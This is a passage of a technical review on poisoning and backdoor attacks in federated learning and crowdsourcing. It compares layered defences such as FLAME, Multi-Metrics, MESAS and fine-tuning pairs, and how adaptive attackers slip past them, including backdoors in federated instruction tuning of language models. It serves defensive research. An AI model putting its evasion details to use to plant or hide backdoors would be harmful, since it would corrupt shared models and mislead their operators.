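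For example, ten people rate the tone of documents on a scale from −100 to 100. The nine honest workers each have a total squared distance of 20,000 from the estimates, and a malicious worker has 10,000 because they answered carefully on other documents. The honest workers' weights are then 2.25 each, and the malicious worker's is 2.94. On one document, the honest workers all answer 40 and the malicious worker answers −60. A plain average gives 30, and weighting by estimated reliability gives 27.3, which is slightly further from the honest workers' answer.

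Fang and colleagues tested an attack on a real dataset of 700 documents and 38 workers, with ten workers per document. When 10% of the workers were malicious, the average error under the aggregation method CRH rose to 93.69. If this figure is a squared distance, as in their method, the typical shift was about 10 points on the 200-point scale. An operator without the true values could easily miss that. Their attacker knew the aggregation method and the other workers' answers. Chen, Yang and colleagues, in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, found that even a small number of malicious workers could overturn labels on real datasets without knowing how the platform combined workers' answers.

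Fang and colleagues proposed two defences, and both substantially reduced the errors. The first divides an item's workers into groups, computes a weighted average for each group, and takes the median of those averages. In the ten-person example, with five groups of two, four groups would give 40, so the median would be 40 and the malicious worker would have no effect on that document. The defence fails if enough of an item's raters are malicious to control most of the groups, which is easier when one person runs several accounts.

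Before computing the final values, the second defence estimates each worker's influence on the results and removes workers whose influence looks suspicious. It is closer to a detection layer because it identifies individual workers, but it could exclude an honest expert who is often right when the others are wrong. A platform can check whether a suspected worker was right by sending the disputed items to new workers or its own staff, which a federated server cannot do.

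## What experiments on combining layers found

Each check and reputation score described so far missed some attackers when used on its own. Combining them might catch more, depending on how the platform combines the results and whether the checks make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of several checks

Suppose a platform runs three checks on every worker and excludes anyone flagged by at least one. Each check has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%, and their errors are independent. An attacker escapes only when all three checks miss, which happens with probability $0.4^3 = 0.064$, so the platform catches 93.6% of attackers. An honest worker passes all three checks with probability $0.95^3 = 0.857$, so the platform also wrongly excludes 14.3% of honest workers.

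The table compares several rules on a platform with 1,000 workers, ten of them malicious.

| Rule for excluding a worker | Malicious workers flagged | Honest workers flagged | Malicious share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check only | 6 | 50 | 11% |
| Any one of three | 9.4 | 141 | 6% |
| At least two of three | 6.5 | 7 | 47% |
| All three | 2.2 | 0.1 | 95% |

Excluding every worker flagged by any of the three checks catches the most attackers, but only about 6% of the workers excluded are attackers. Requiring two flags catches more attackers than using one check alone, and a larger share of the workers it excludes are attackers. Requiring all three flags almost never excludes an honest worker, but it misses nearly eight of the ten attackers.

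These figures are for one round. If the platform repeated the checks for ten rounds and the errors were independent each time, 79% of honest workers would be flagged at least once.

Extra checks catch no more attackers if they all miss the same ones. Suppose four of the ten attackers keep every measurement normal, and all three checks catch the other six. Excluding every worker flagged by at least one check then catches six attackers, the same as a single check, but still excludes 141 honest workers. If the checks' mistakes about honest workers were independent, requiring all three flags would catch the same six attackers and exclude almost no one else. But checks tend to make the same mistakes, since an honest worker with rare data may look unusual in distance, direction and loss. If all three flag the same 5% of honest workers as well as the same attackers, every rule gives the same result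 as a single check.

If the platform rejects a contribution only when its layers agree, an adaptive attacker also has an easier task, because it needs to pass only one check. So extra layers help most when they rely on different evidence. In R2CFL, for example, the reputation score adds little to the filter's results because it depends on them.

### FLAME: a filter, a size limit and noise

A combination can also protect the model without identifying every attacker. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, designed a defence with three layers. In each round, the server does the following:

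1. It compares the directions of the workers' updates, keeps one cluster containing more than half of the workers, and rejects everyone else.
2. It finds the median length of all the updates and shrinks any longer update in the cluster to that length.
3. It averages these updates and adds a small random number to each parameter of the result. The size of this noise is proportional to the median length.

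The noise acts as a removal layer. A weak backdoor depends on small changes to the parameters, which random changes can overwhelm. Noise also damages the model's normal behaviour, so the other two layers are meant to reduce the amount needed. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on traffic from household devices, with 100 workers per round, 40 of them malicious.

| Layers in use | Attack success, noise 0.01 | Accuracy, noise 0.01 | Attack success, noise 0.10 | Accuracy, noise 0.10 |
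|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54.2% |
| Clustering and noise | 0% | 80.5% | 0% | 66.1% |
| Clustering, clipping and noise | 0% | 100% | 0% | 87.6% |

Noise alone removed the backdoor only at a level that cut the model's accuracy almost in half. With all three layers, a tenth of that noise removed the backdoor without lowering accuracy.

In another test, 80 of 200 workers sent malicious updates that were not clearly separated from the honest ones. Judging by the reported rates, FLAME's clustering rejected only about five of the 80 attackers but about 80 of the 120 honest workers, so about two thirds of the updates FLAME averaged were malicious. The backdoor succeeded every time with clustering alone and never with all three layers, where accuracy was 100%. Nguyen and colleagues explain that updates close enough to the honest ones to pass the filter have a weak effect,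 which the noise then cancels. A platform that paid only accepted workers would still have paid nearly all the attackers and refused two thirds of the honest workers.

The settings matter as much as the choice of layers. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a simple stack of ordinary two-group clustering, a fixed limit on update size and a fixed amount of noise. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor still succeeded 51.9% of the time with this stack, and accuracy fell to 60.2%. With FLAME, the backdoor's success rate was 0% and accuracy was 89.9%. FLAME adjusts its limit and noise in every round because honest updates get smaller as training proceeds.

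The case for FLAME depends on experiments because its theoretical support is limited. Its noise calculation draws on differential privacy, a definition that limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. The probability can change by a factor of up to about $e^{\varepsilon}$. Nguyen and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 3,705 for images, which makes the limit so loose that it excludes almost nothing. Their proof about the effect of the other layers covers only linear models.

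Other researchers got worse results from FLAME. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, found that it cut the success rate of most backdoors they tried on CIFAR-10 to about 5% or less, but lowered accuracy by around six points. When 40% of the workers in each round were malicious and divided a backdoor among themselves, the backdoor still succeeded 37% of the time.

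Adding a detection layer can leave a platform worse off than having no defence. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2023) tested FLAME with nine malicious workers out of 20. The backdoor's success rate was 43% with no defence and 79% with FLAME. A filter can have this effect if it rejects more honest updates than malicious ones, because the attackers then make up a larger share of the average.

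### Many statistics in one filter

Another way to combine evidence is to have one filter examine several statistics of each update. Multi-Metrics, the defence that Huang and colleagues proposed, uses three measures of how far a worker's model has moved from the shared model:

- Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance.
- Manhattan distance adds up the absolute changes to all parameters, so many tiny changes count for more than they do in Euclidean distance.
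- Cosine similarity compares directions.

For each measure, the server adds up the differences between a worker's value and everyone else's. It then combines the three totals into a single score that allows for correlations between them:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{x^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,x}$$

Here $x$ is the list of a worker's three totals, and $\Sigma$ describes how the totals vary together across workers. With only two measures, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between them, a worker with totals of 2 and 2 gets a score of 2.05. A worker with totals of 3 and 1 gets 4.92, although the sum is the same, because one measure is rarely high when the other is low. The filter can therefore detect an unusual combination of values that would each look ordinary alone.

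Huang and colleagues tested versions of the defence with different measures against the backdoor they considered the hardest to detect, which used unusual examples and kept its updates small. Without a defence, the backdoor succeeded 55% of the time on CIFAR-10.

| Measures used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Euclidean | 54.1% |
| Manhattan | 64.8% |
| Cosine | 66.8% |
| Manhattan and Euclidean | 67.4% |
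| Cosine and Euclidean | 63.8% |
| Manhattan and cosine | 6.6% |
| All three | 3.1% |

No single measure helped much, and two of the three pairs failed too. Nearly all the benefit came from using Manhattan distance and direction together. How the server combined the measures mattered just as much. When it only scaled the three measures to a common range, without allowing for correlations, the attack succeeded 62% of the time. The full version had an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 87.1% for plain averaging.

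Like R2CFL, Multi-Metrics accepts a fixed quota of updates, so it too can reject updates from honest workers. The version that later researchers tested accepted 30% of updates, or six workers out of 20. If eight of the 20 were malicious and the server rejected them all, it would still have to reject half of the 12 honest workers. Multi-Metrics also weights the accepted updates by the number of examples each worker reports having. FLAME weights workers equally because a malicious worker could overstate that number.

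Krauß and Dmitrienko's defence, MESAS, has no quota for removing workers. It examines six statistics for the whole model and for each layer of the network: how far the model moved, in what direction, how many parameters increased, the variance of the parameters, and the largest and smallest changes to any parameter. For each statistic, the server compares the workers above the median with those below it. If everyone is honest, the two halves should be spread out in much the same way. If statistical tests show a significant difference, the server divides the workers into two clusters and removes the smaller one. It repeats this until no test shows a significant difference.

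The CIFAR-10 tests used 20 workers, nine of them malicious. In the version with unevenly distributed data, the researchers randomly chose which classes each worker held and in what proportions.

| Defence | Attack success, even data | Attack success, uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 77.4% |
| Krum | 83.5% | 89.1% |
| FLAME | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| FLTrust | 23.1% | 81.6% |
| MESAS | 1.9% | 2.4% |

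MESAS usually rejected no more than two honest workers. It classified 95% to 100% of workers correctly under three untargeted attacks. Krauß and Dmitrienko then tried to defeat their own defence. They kept four of the six statistics within the honest range at once, but the attack showed up in the variance or in the number of parameters that had increased. In a few runs they brought the variance into range too, but this badly damaged the model's accuracy.

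Krauß and Dmitrienko, who developed MESAS, ran these experiments themselves, and in most of them the attack began after 50 clean rounds. Running so many statistical tests also raises the risk of false alarms. MESAS applies three tests to each of six statistics, which makes 18 tests before the server examines any individual layer of the network. If each test had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the tests were independent, 17% of rounds without an attacker would produce at least one. Krauß and Dmitrienko report that MESAS did not slow training when nobody attacked, so the real rate may be lower.

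Both filters compute their statistics from the same updates, so an attacker who could match honest updates on every statistic would pass both. But matching more statistics limits how strong the backdoor can be. In FLAME's test with 80 attackers, the updates that passed the filter had so little effect that noise could cancel it.

### The theory behind Hammer and Anvil

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, built a theory on this idea. It describes each backdoor attack by one number, its deviation:

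$$\delta = \big\| \text{expected average honest update} - \text{expected average malicious update} \big\|$$

The theory divides defences into two types. The "anvil" consists of filters and robust aggregation, which work best against large deviations. Filters detect malicious updates more easily when those updates are far from the honest ones, and robust aggregation limits the effect of extreme updates. The "hammer" is removal, which works best against small deviations because a backdoor that has hardly changed the model takes little further training to erase. To remove a backdoor that has changed the model a lot, the server would have to alter the model so much that it also lost much of its normal accuracy.

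According to the theory, each filter or robust rule stops every attack with a deviation above some threshold $\delta_1$, and each removal method erases every backdoor with a deviation below some threshold $\delta_2$. An attacker facing both can succeed only in the gap between them:

$$\delta_2 \le \delta \le \delta_1$$

Suppose a filter stops deviations above 5 and fine-tuning erases those below 3. An attack with a deviation of 4 gets past both. If better fine-tuning erased deviations below 6, the gap would close. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences closes the gap completely.

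*BackFed* (2025), an independent benchmark of backdoor attacks, supports the first half of this account. It found that median-type rules could not stop attackers who took part in many rounds, but did better against attackers who sent one greatly enlarged update, because that update stood out more. None of the robust aggregation rules it tested reliably stopped backdoors whose features the attackers optimised during training.

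The theory's thresholds are much less certain. Fenaux and colleagues argue for them informally and assume a single distance determines whether an attack succeeds. Huang and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with that assumption, because Euclidean distance alone was almost useless against their hardest attack, while Manhattan distance and direction together detected it. Two attacks with the same $\delta$ can evidently differ in how easy they are to detect, and perhaps also in how easy they are to erase.

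FLAME's classification is also debatable. Fenaux and colleagues treat it as part of the anvil and argue that its three layers share a weakness against small deviations. But FLAME's noise is meant to erase small deviations, so it could count as a hammer. In that case, FLAME already combined the two types, and their tests show that it was still weak against small deviations.

### How the pairs performed

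For the removal layer, Fenaux and colleagues fine-tuned the shared model for 100 passes over 2,000 clean examples. They adapted an existing method for models trained in one place. That method starts with unusually large training steps, which often destroyed federated models, so the researchers capped the step size. Since the server can't measure attack success, it keeps the version with the highest accuracy. In all 12 cases the researchers checked, this was the same version they would have chosen if they had known the attack success rate.

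Fenaux and colleagues tested six filters and robust rules with 20 workers on CIFAR-10, first alone and then with fine-tuning. The attacker knew the defence, its settings and every honest update in the round before sending its own. Very few real attackers would know this much, so this was a demanding test. The researchers called a defence broken if the attack succeeded at least half the time.

Median-of-means, one of the robust rules, averages the updates within random groups and takes the median of those averages for each parameter. The repeated version does this ten times and averages the results.

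| Defence | Malicious workers needed to break it alone | Needed with fine-tuning | Attack success with fine-tuning | Accuracy with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| Repeated median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 94.3% | 81.2% |

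The tests used at most eight malicious workers, partly because Krum's guarantee requires a clear honest majority. With eight malicious workers and no fine-tuning, the attack's success rate was between 98% and 100% against every defence in the table. Fine-tuning alone also failed, since a single malicious worker achieved a success rate of 87.5%. Combining fine-tuning with FLAME, Krum or Multi-Metrics reduced the success rate by more than 60 percentage points, even though each layer had failed separately.

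All six pairs combine the two types, as they should under the theory, but three failed. The theory can explain each failure as the result of a remaining gap, but it does not predict which pairs will have one. Operators would have to test each pair.

With eight attackers, the three successful pairs also made the model between 5 and 10 points less accurate than it was with no defence. The undefended model classified 84.6% of images correctly, although the backdoor succeeded almost every time, so an operator who compared models by accuracy alone would have chosen the backdoored one. Adding fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about five points for FLAME and about four for Krum, but raised it by one point for Multi-Metrics.

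The three pairs also held on CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven data and on MNIST digits, again with eight malicious workers out of 20.

| Filter paired with fine-tuning | Uneven CIFAR-10: attack success | Accuracy | MNIST: attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 12.6% | 70.1% | 21.8% | 97.7% |
| Krum | 19.9% | 73.3% | 11.7% | 97.8% |
| Multi-Metrics | 37.9% | 74.3% | 37.1% | 97.6% |

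Uneven data hardly changed attack success rates but lowered accuracy by three to five points. Accuracy might have dropped more on rare classes, since the clean set of 2,000 may contain few examples from those classes, but Fenaux and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

Four attacks from earlier research, none adapted to the defence, had little effect. With eight malicious workers, the attack success rate was about 3% or 4% in 11 of the 12 tests. In the other test, an attack with enlarged updates reached 21.7% against Krum and fine-tuning.

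### What "unbroken" leaves open

The 50% threshold is lenient. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's chosen feature still changed the answer for more than one image in three under Multi-Metrics and fine-tuning. If images failed independently, an attacker who tried three would succeed at least once 73% of the time. With a 10% threshold, none of the three pairs would have passed any of the three sets of tests with the adaptive attacker. Fine-tuning still helped FLAME considerably, reducing the attack's success rate from 98% to 14%.

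The tests may also have missed the most dangerous attacks. Fenaux and colleagues optimised each attack against the filter or robust rule, and then added fine-tuning. They argue that the best attack on the filter must also be the best attack on both layers together, because it has the largest deviation that the filter will accept, and a larger deviation is harder to erase. But if other properties of a backdoor also affect whether it survives fine-tuning, an attacker who prepared for both layers could do better. The optimisation also isn't guaranteed to find the best attack even on the filter. In other work, fine-tuning failed to remove some configurations of Choudhary and colleagues' backdoor, and the existing proofs of removal don't cover image classifiers.

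Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on 13 earlier or single-type defences but tested only seven. They argue that the other six rely on principles they had already defeated, and they make a similar argument about MESAS, whose code is not public. Krauß and Dmitrienko's attacker did not see the honest updates. An attacker who did might be able to match all six statistics, but no one has tested this, so it is still unclear whether MESAS resists adaptive attackers.

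An operator also needs two things that many federations lack. The first is clean, labelled data that resembles the workers' data. The 2,000 examples were 4% of the training set, slightly less than an average worker held. More data brought little further benefit, so one trusted worker's dataset is enough. The second is access to individual updates, which the filter has to compare. If the server received only the sum of the updates, fine-tuning could still run, because it needs only the finished shared model. But the server would lose the filter, which limits how large a deviation can get through.

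Nguyen and colleagues built a version of FLAME in which two servers share the computation so that neither can read an update. A single round with 100 workers and a word-prediction model took about six hours. The privacy protection adds more time than the filtering, because ordinary filters are fast. MESAS took 24 seconds for 20 workers, compared with 0.1 seconds for plain averaging.

Hammer and Anvil tested only backdoors. An untargeted attack would be easier to notice, but removing it might be harder, because fine-tuning on a small dataset can't replace everything that honest workers would have taught the model. Nguyen and colleagues ran one untargeted test of FLAME. Without a defence, the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 46.7%. With FLAME, accuracy was 91.3%.

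### Text models and other combinations

Fenaux and colleagues left text and audio to future work, but others had already tested some of the component filters on text. FLAME reduced the success rate of a backdoor in next-word prediction from 100% to 0%, and Multi-Metrics reduced that of a backdoor in a tweet classifier from 89.2% to 5.8%. MESAS classified every worker correctly in a test on film reviews. The models in these tests were all small compared with current language models.

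*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) tested filters on language models that workers jointly train to follow instructions. Krum and another filter, FreqFed, kept attack success close to zero while most workers had entirely clean data. They failed when a few poisoned examples were spread across many workers, because each worker's update then looked normal and the filters had no clean majority to use as a reference. Poisoned examples could spread this way without any worker intending harm, for example if many workers collected training text from the same contaminated source. Removal might help, since it doesn't depend on most workers being clean, but the study did not test it.

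Some researchers prefer a different pairing. *FLAegis* (2025) first tries to detect and exclude attackers, then uses robust aggregation to limit the damage from any it missed. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) also favours a filter followed by robust aggregation, citing recent evidence that this is particularly effective against poisoning. In Fenaux and colleagues' theory, both layers belong to the anvil, which stops large deviations, so the pair would leave small ones untouched. The two views may be compatible, because untargeted poisoning has to move the model a long way to do much damage. Two layers that stop large deviations could therefore be enough against it, but a backdoor can work with a much smaller change.

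*A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (2023) used a filter and a removal method together as a baseline, pairing FLTrust with neuron clipping, which repairs a model after training. The paper's own defence outperformed this pair. It treats training as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker responds. The server develops its defence against simulated attackers beforehand, then adjusts it during the real training. In *Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024), this approach also performed well against mixtures of untargeted and backdoor attacks whose type the server did not know. Its success probably depends on how closely the simulated attackers resemble the real ones.

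*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), a study of water treatment, tested the combination most like the independent checks in the opening arithmetic. It adds a check on the sensor data that workers train on, and uses robust aggregation to handle their updates. The data check gives the platform new evidence, which another statistic of the updates would not. Without it, four of the seven aggregation rules accepted between 73% and 100% of the updates trained on false sensor readings. The check neutralised this kind of poisoning, but protection against workers who altered their updates directly still depended on the aggregation rule. Krum accepted none of the updates trained on false readings, but recall still fell by 9.2 points because Krum uses only one worker's update in each round.

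Nobody has compared these combinations under the same conditions. Raj P V and colleagues note that studies use different datasets, attacks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. Defences can also be hard to reproduce. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of backdoor defences for detecting network intrusions, tried to rebuild a 2026 defence called P4P from its description. The rebuilt version did not transfer to the new setting, but the study drew no conclusion about P4P itself because P4P's official code was not yet available. As of early December 2026, no independent replication of *Hammer and Anvil* appears to have been published. Fenaux and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could test the three successful pairs against an attacker who prepares for both layers.

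## What changes when attacks and defences are tested under realistic conditions

Most of the tests described so far gave the attacker control of between a fifth and nearly half of the workers, often in every round. The attacker in *Hammer and Anvil* could also see every honest update before sending its own. Some researchers argue that nobody could attack a large federation under these conditions, so the tests exaggerate the danger. Others have found that many tests of defences are too easy. Both criticisms can apply to the same experiment, which may give the attacker too many workers and also use data that makes malicious updates easy to spot.

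### The case that the danger is overstated

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that a large federation is protected mainly by the difficulty of controlling enough of its devices to attack it. Some of the team worked at Google, which uses federated learning to train its phone keyboard. Earlier studies of untargeted attacks had typically used 50 to 100 workers, all taking part in every round, with 20% to 50% of them malicious. The keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them.

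They estimate that a phone costs about $25. The attacker would also have to break its security, avoid malware scanners and keep the malicious code working as the app changed. Someone with that much access could make money more directly, for example through bank fraud or ransomware.

"Back to the Drawing Board" considers eight combinations of what an attacker can see and control, and judges two of them realistic. In the first, the attacker corrupts the data on devices without breaking into them or seeing the model, and might reach 0.1% of workers. In the second, the attacker takes over devices and can send any update, but might reach only 0.01% of workers.

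The same share of devices costs much less on a small platform. At $25 each, 25% of a billion phones would cost $6.25 billion, while 25% of a platform with 10,000 workers would cost $62,500.

### Untargeted attacks on a large fleet

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these shares on three datasets: FEMNIST (characters handwritten by many people), CIFAR-10 and Purchase (shopping records). They simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 workers, with 25 or 50 taking part in each round. The table gives the accuracy for plain averaging that they report in their introduction.

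| Dataset | No attack | False data from 0.1% of workers | Any update from 0.01% of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain, because the results section instead gives losses of about five points for false data and two for manipulated updates. The smallest share is also hard to interpret on CIFAR-10, where 0.01% of 1,000 workers is a tenth of one worker.

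Plain averaging looks safer than it is because accuracy here means the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. With 34,000 workers and 50 picked per round, an attacker who controls 0.01% of them would have a worker picked about once in 200 rounds, so the model could learn a good deal before a malicious update of unlimited size stopped further learning. The final model could still be useless, though an operator who tested the model every round would notice the collapse and could go back to an earlier version.

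Simple defences did better. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or trimmed mean (which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest), the attacks lowered accuracy by no more than one point at the realistic shares of malicious workers. Even when 1% of workers were malicious, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran a slow attack for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of workers malicious. It did not affect accuracy under Multi-Krum or trimmed mean, and lowered it by less than five points under norm clipping.

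They therefore recommend defences that need little computation. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, about 12.5 million comparisons in a round with 5,000 workers, whereas clipping measures each update once. Limiting how much data each worker may train on also protected well against false data. The training program could presumably enforce this limit, since an attacker who can only supply false data doesn't control the program.

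How reassuring these results are depends on what counts as a small loss. The paper justifies its focus on untargeted attacks on the grounds that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter commercially, and that a provider might never notice it for lack of a reliable benchmark. Yet it later describes losses of two and five points as very low.

The results also don't extend to backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that mislabelled data can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, even though similar data has no effect on an undefended server when used in an untargeted attack.

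### Backdoors with a tenth of the workers or fewer

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the argument to backdoors. They simulated 100 workers, of whom between 1% and 10% were malicious, and picked ten at random in each round. The six datasets covered images, text and tables. The server used plain averaging with no defence. They justified this setup with a survey of what platforms offer.

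Researchers compared ideal conditions, where data was spread evenly across identical devices, with practical ones, where data was uneven, some devices did less training and some lost their connection. They measured the attack success rate over the last tenth of the rounds and recorded its average and variation, because a high rate in the final round alone could be due to chance.

Under ideal conditions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets. Under practical conditions, the results depended on the data:

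- On Texas100, a table of hospital records, an attack using rare inputs stayed effective, while three others had much lower success rates.
- On Purchase100, which contains shopping records, a backdoor divided among several workers reached a high success rate at one share of attackers. The model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same share, so an operator would have noticed.
- On CIFAR-10 and two text datasets, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still had high success rates.

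Adding malicious workers did not always strengthen an attack, and success rates often varied widely from round to round. Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstates the risk but backdoors remain a real threat. They advise operators to watch for instability as well as low accuracy, though instability would also trigger false alarms when data is uneven.

The strong results on text and CIFAR-10 matter most for this report's question, especially because the text attacks were among those that reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. However, no detection layer was active, so the study shows only that random selection and uneven conditions didn't stop these backdoors. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of random selection, because the two conditions, as the paper describes them, differ in data, devices and connections.

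The two studies also differ in what they treat as realistic. The smallest share Chen and colleagues tested, 1%, is ten times the largest share Shejwalkar and colleagues considered practical.

Researchers have found a similar gap in vertical federated learning, where participants hold different information about the same people. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) reports that methods that do well in synthetic set-ups can fail under realistic conditions, and that results for both attacks and defences are highly sensitive to test design.

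### Weak tests also flatter defences

In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences and found six recurring weaknesses in how researchers had tested the defences.

| Weakness | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Easy data, mainly MNIST digits | about 30% |
| Data spread evenly among workers | about 50% |
| A slow training algorithm | about 40% |
| No test with a large fleet | 76% |
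| Simple attacks, such as random noise | about 40% |
| No accuracy figures for individual workers | 96% |

They then re-tested three defences, usually with 20% of workers malicious and an untargeted attack. With trimmed mean, the attack lowered accuracy by at most two points on MNIST but by up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. The MNIST result is weak evidence that trimmed mean works, because the digits are so easy to learn that the attack could do little damage.

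Uneven data had a similar effect in tests on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. When Khan and colleagues made the data more uneven, accuracy fell from 88% to 86% without an attack and from 80% to 59% with one. A stronger attack lowered it to 51%. A test with evenly spread data and the weaker attack would not have shown most of this damage.

FLDetector, which compares each worker's update with a predicted one, classified every worker correctly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, even after the researchers added noise to the data. On FEMNIST, each worker holds one person's handwriting, so honest updates differ more, and FLDetector flagged none of the workers, including the attackers. It also missed at least some attackers in nearly every test where they had adapted to it.

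The third defence, FedRecover, repairs a model after an attack. The server stores every update during training. Once it has identified the attackers, it retrains the model without them, estimating most of the honest workers' updates instead of asking those workers to train again. On MNIST, this raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, one point below the level before the attack. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the repaired models were 11 and 19 points below their pre-attack levels.

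FedRecover also depends on an earlier layer to identify the attackers. When that layer missed 30% of the attackers and wrongly removed 30% of honest workers, the repaired FEMNIST model reached 67% accuracy, compared with 66% for the attacked model and 82% for a model trained without any attack. In another test, retraining from scratch with only honest workers gave 80% accuracy, compared with 76% for FedRecover with the same amount of communication.

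The six weaknesses make defences look better in different ways. A slow training algorithm gives the attacker more rounds to do damage, which exaggerates the attack's effect and makes repairing the model look more valuable. In the original FedRecover study, the attack lowered accuracy on MNIST from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds of slow training. With standard federated averaging, the model reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the same attack lowered it only to 96%.

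Overall accuracy can also make a model look more robust than it is. Khan and colleagues changed CIFAR-10 so that one class had ten times as many examples as each of the others. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, compared with 43% on the balanced data, but accuracy averaged across classes was only 27%. The overall figure was higher because the attack affected the large class less than the others, and that class dominated the overall figure.

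One test by Khan and colleagues also found that the danger is overstated. They trained a language model on posts from about 300,000 users of the website Stack Overflow, picking 50 per round. Under plain averaging, the attack did serious damage when 20% of users were malicious, which would mean controlling about 60,000 devices. It had no effect when less than 2% were malicious. The two papers' corrections are compatible, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr worked on both. Large fleets of devices resist untargeted attacks well, but small, easy experiments are poor evidence that a defence works.

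### What random selection does

Random selection provides much of the reassurance, because an attacker can't decide when its workers take part. Chen and colleagues consider a server that picks ten of 100 workers per round and an attack that requires at least four of those ten to be malicious in 99% of rounds. They calculate that the attacker would need to control 71 workers, treating the ten picks as independent. If the server never picks the same worker twice in a round, the attacker would need 69, which is still too many to be realistic.

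An attack that needs only one malicious worker at a time is much easier. The table gives the share of rounds in which the server would pick a given number of attackers.

| Malicious workers out of 100 | At least one picked | At least four picked | At least five picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 42% | 0.03% | under 0.001% |
| 10 | 67% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| 20 | 90% | 11% | 2.5% |

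With ten malicious workers, two rounds out of three include at least one of them. Random selection mainly prevents them from acting together. It doesn't reduce their average influence, since they still send a tenth of all updates.

Chen and colleagues also put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row at 0.001%. That is the chance that the server picks one particular worker in all five rounds. An attacker with ten workers doesn't need the same one picked each time, and the chance that every round includes at least one of the ten is 13%.

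Selecting workers at random can even weaken robust aggregation. Rules such as the median need malicious workers to be a minority of those selected, and a small random sample will occasionally not meet that condition. If ten of 100 workers are malicious and each round selects ten, the chance that at least half of those selected are malicious is 0.07% per round. Over 2,000 rounds, the number Chen and colleagues ran in their image tests, the chance of this happening at least once is 74%. The aggregation rule gives no guarantee in such a round, though the attack may still fail.

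Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculated how many workers a server should pick to avoid this. Let $\beta$ be the malicious share of all workers, $T$ the number of rounds and $p$ the required probability that attackers stay in the minority throughout. It is enough to pick:

$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln\big(4T/(1-p)\big)}{D} \right\rceil + 2 \quad\text{workers, where}\quad D = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{4\beta(1-\beta)}$$

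The brackets mean rounding up. With 150 workers, 15 of them malicious, 500 rounds and a 99% probability, the formula gives 26 workers per round. With 2,000 rounds and the same malicious share, it gives 29, almost three times as many as the ten in the example.

The formula is conservative. When 30 of 150 workers are malicious, it gives 57 as the number to pick per round, but in an experiment by Allouah and colleagues, training failed only when the server picked fewer than 30. Picking more workers than necessary brings little further benefit.

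Random selection from a large fleet also removes evidence that a server could use to identify attackers. In the FEMNIST simulation with 34,000 workers, the average worker took part 0.7 times in 500 rounds. A test that adds up small deviations over hundreds of a worker's rounds can't work there, and a reputation score would have almost no data to use. Khan and colleagues consider FLDetector and FedRecover unsuitable for such fleets for this reason. Allouah and colleagues make a similar point about noise-reducing methods such as momentum. A large fleet can therefore limit the damage from untargeted attacks while making it harder to identify the attackers.

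### Attacks that need a burst and attacks that need only persistence

*BackFed* compared the two kinds of attack on CIFAR-10. Ten of the 100 workers were malicious, and the server picked ten workers per round. In the steady attack, the malicious workers poisoned their updates whenever the server picked them, over 300 rounds. In the burst attack, they took part in only one round and greatly enlarged their updates. The table gives the success rate of a backdoor that used a fixed pattern of pixels.

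| Aggregation rule | Steady attack | Single burst |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |

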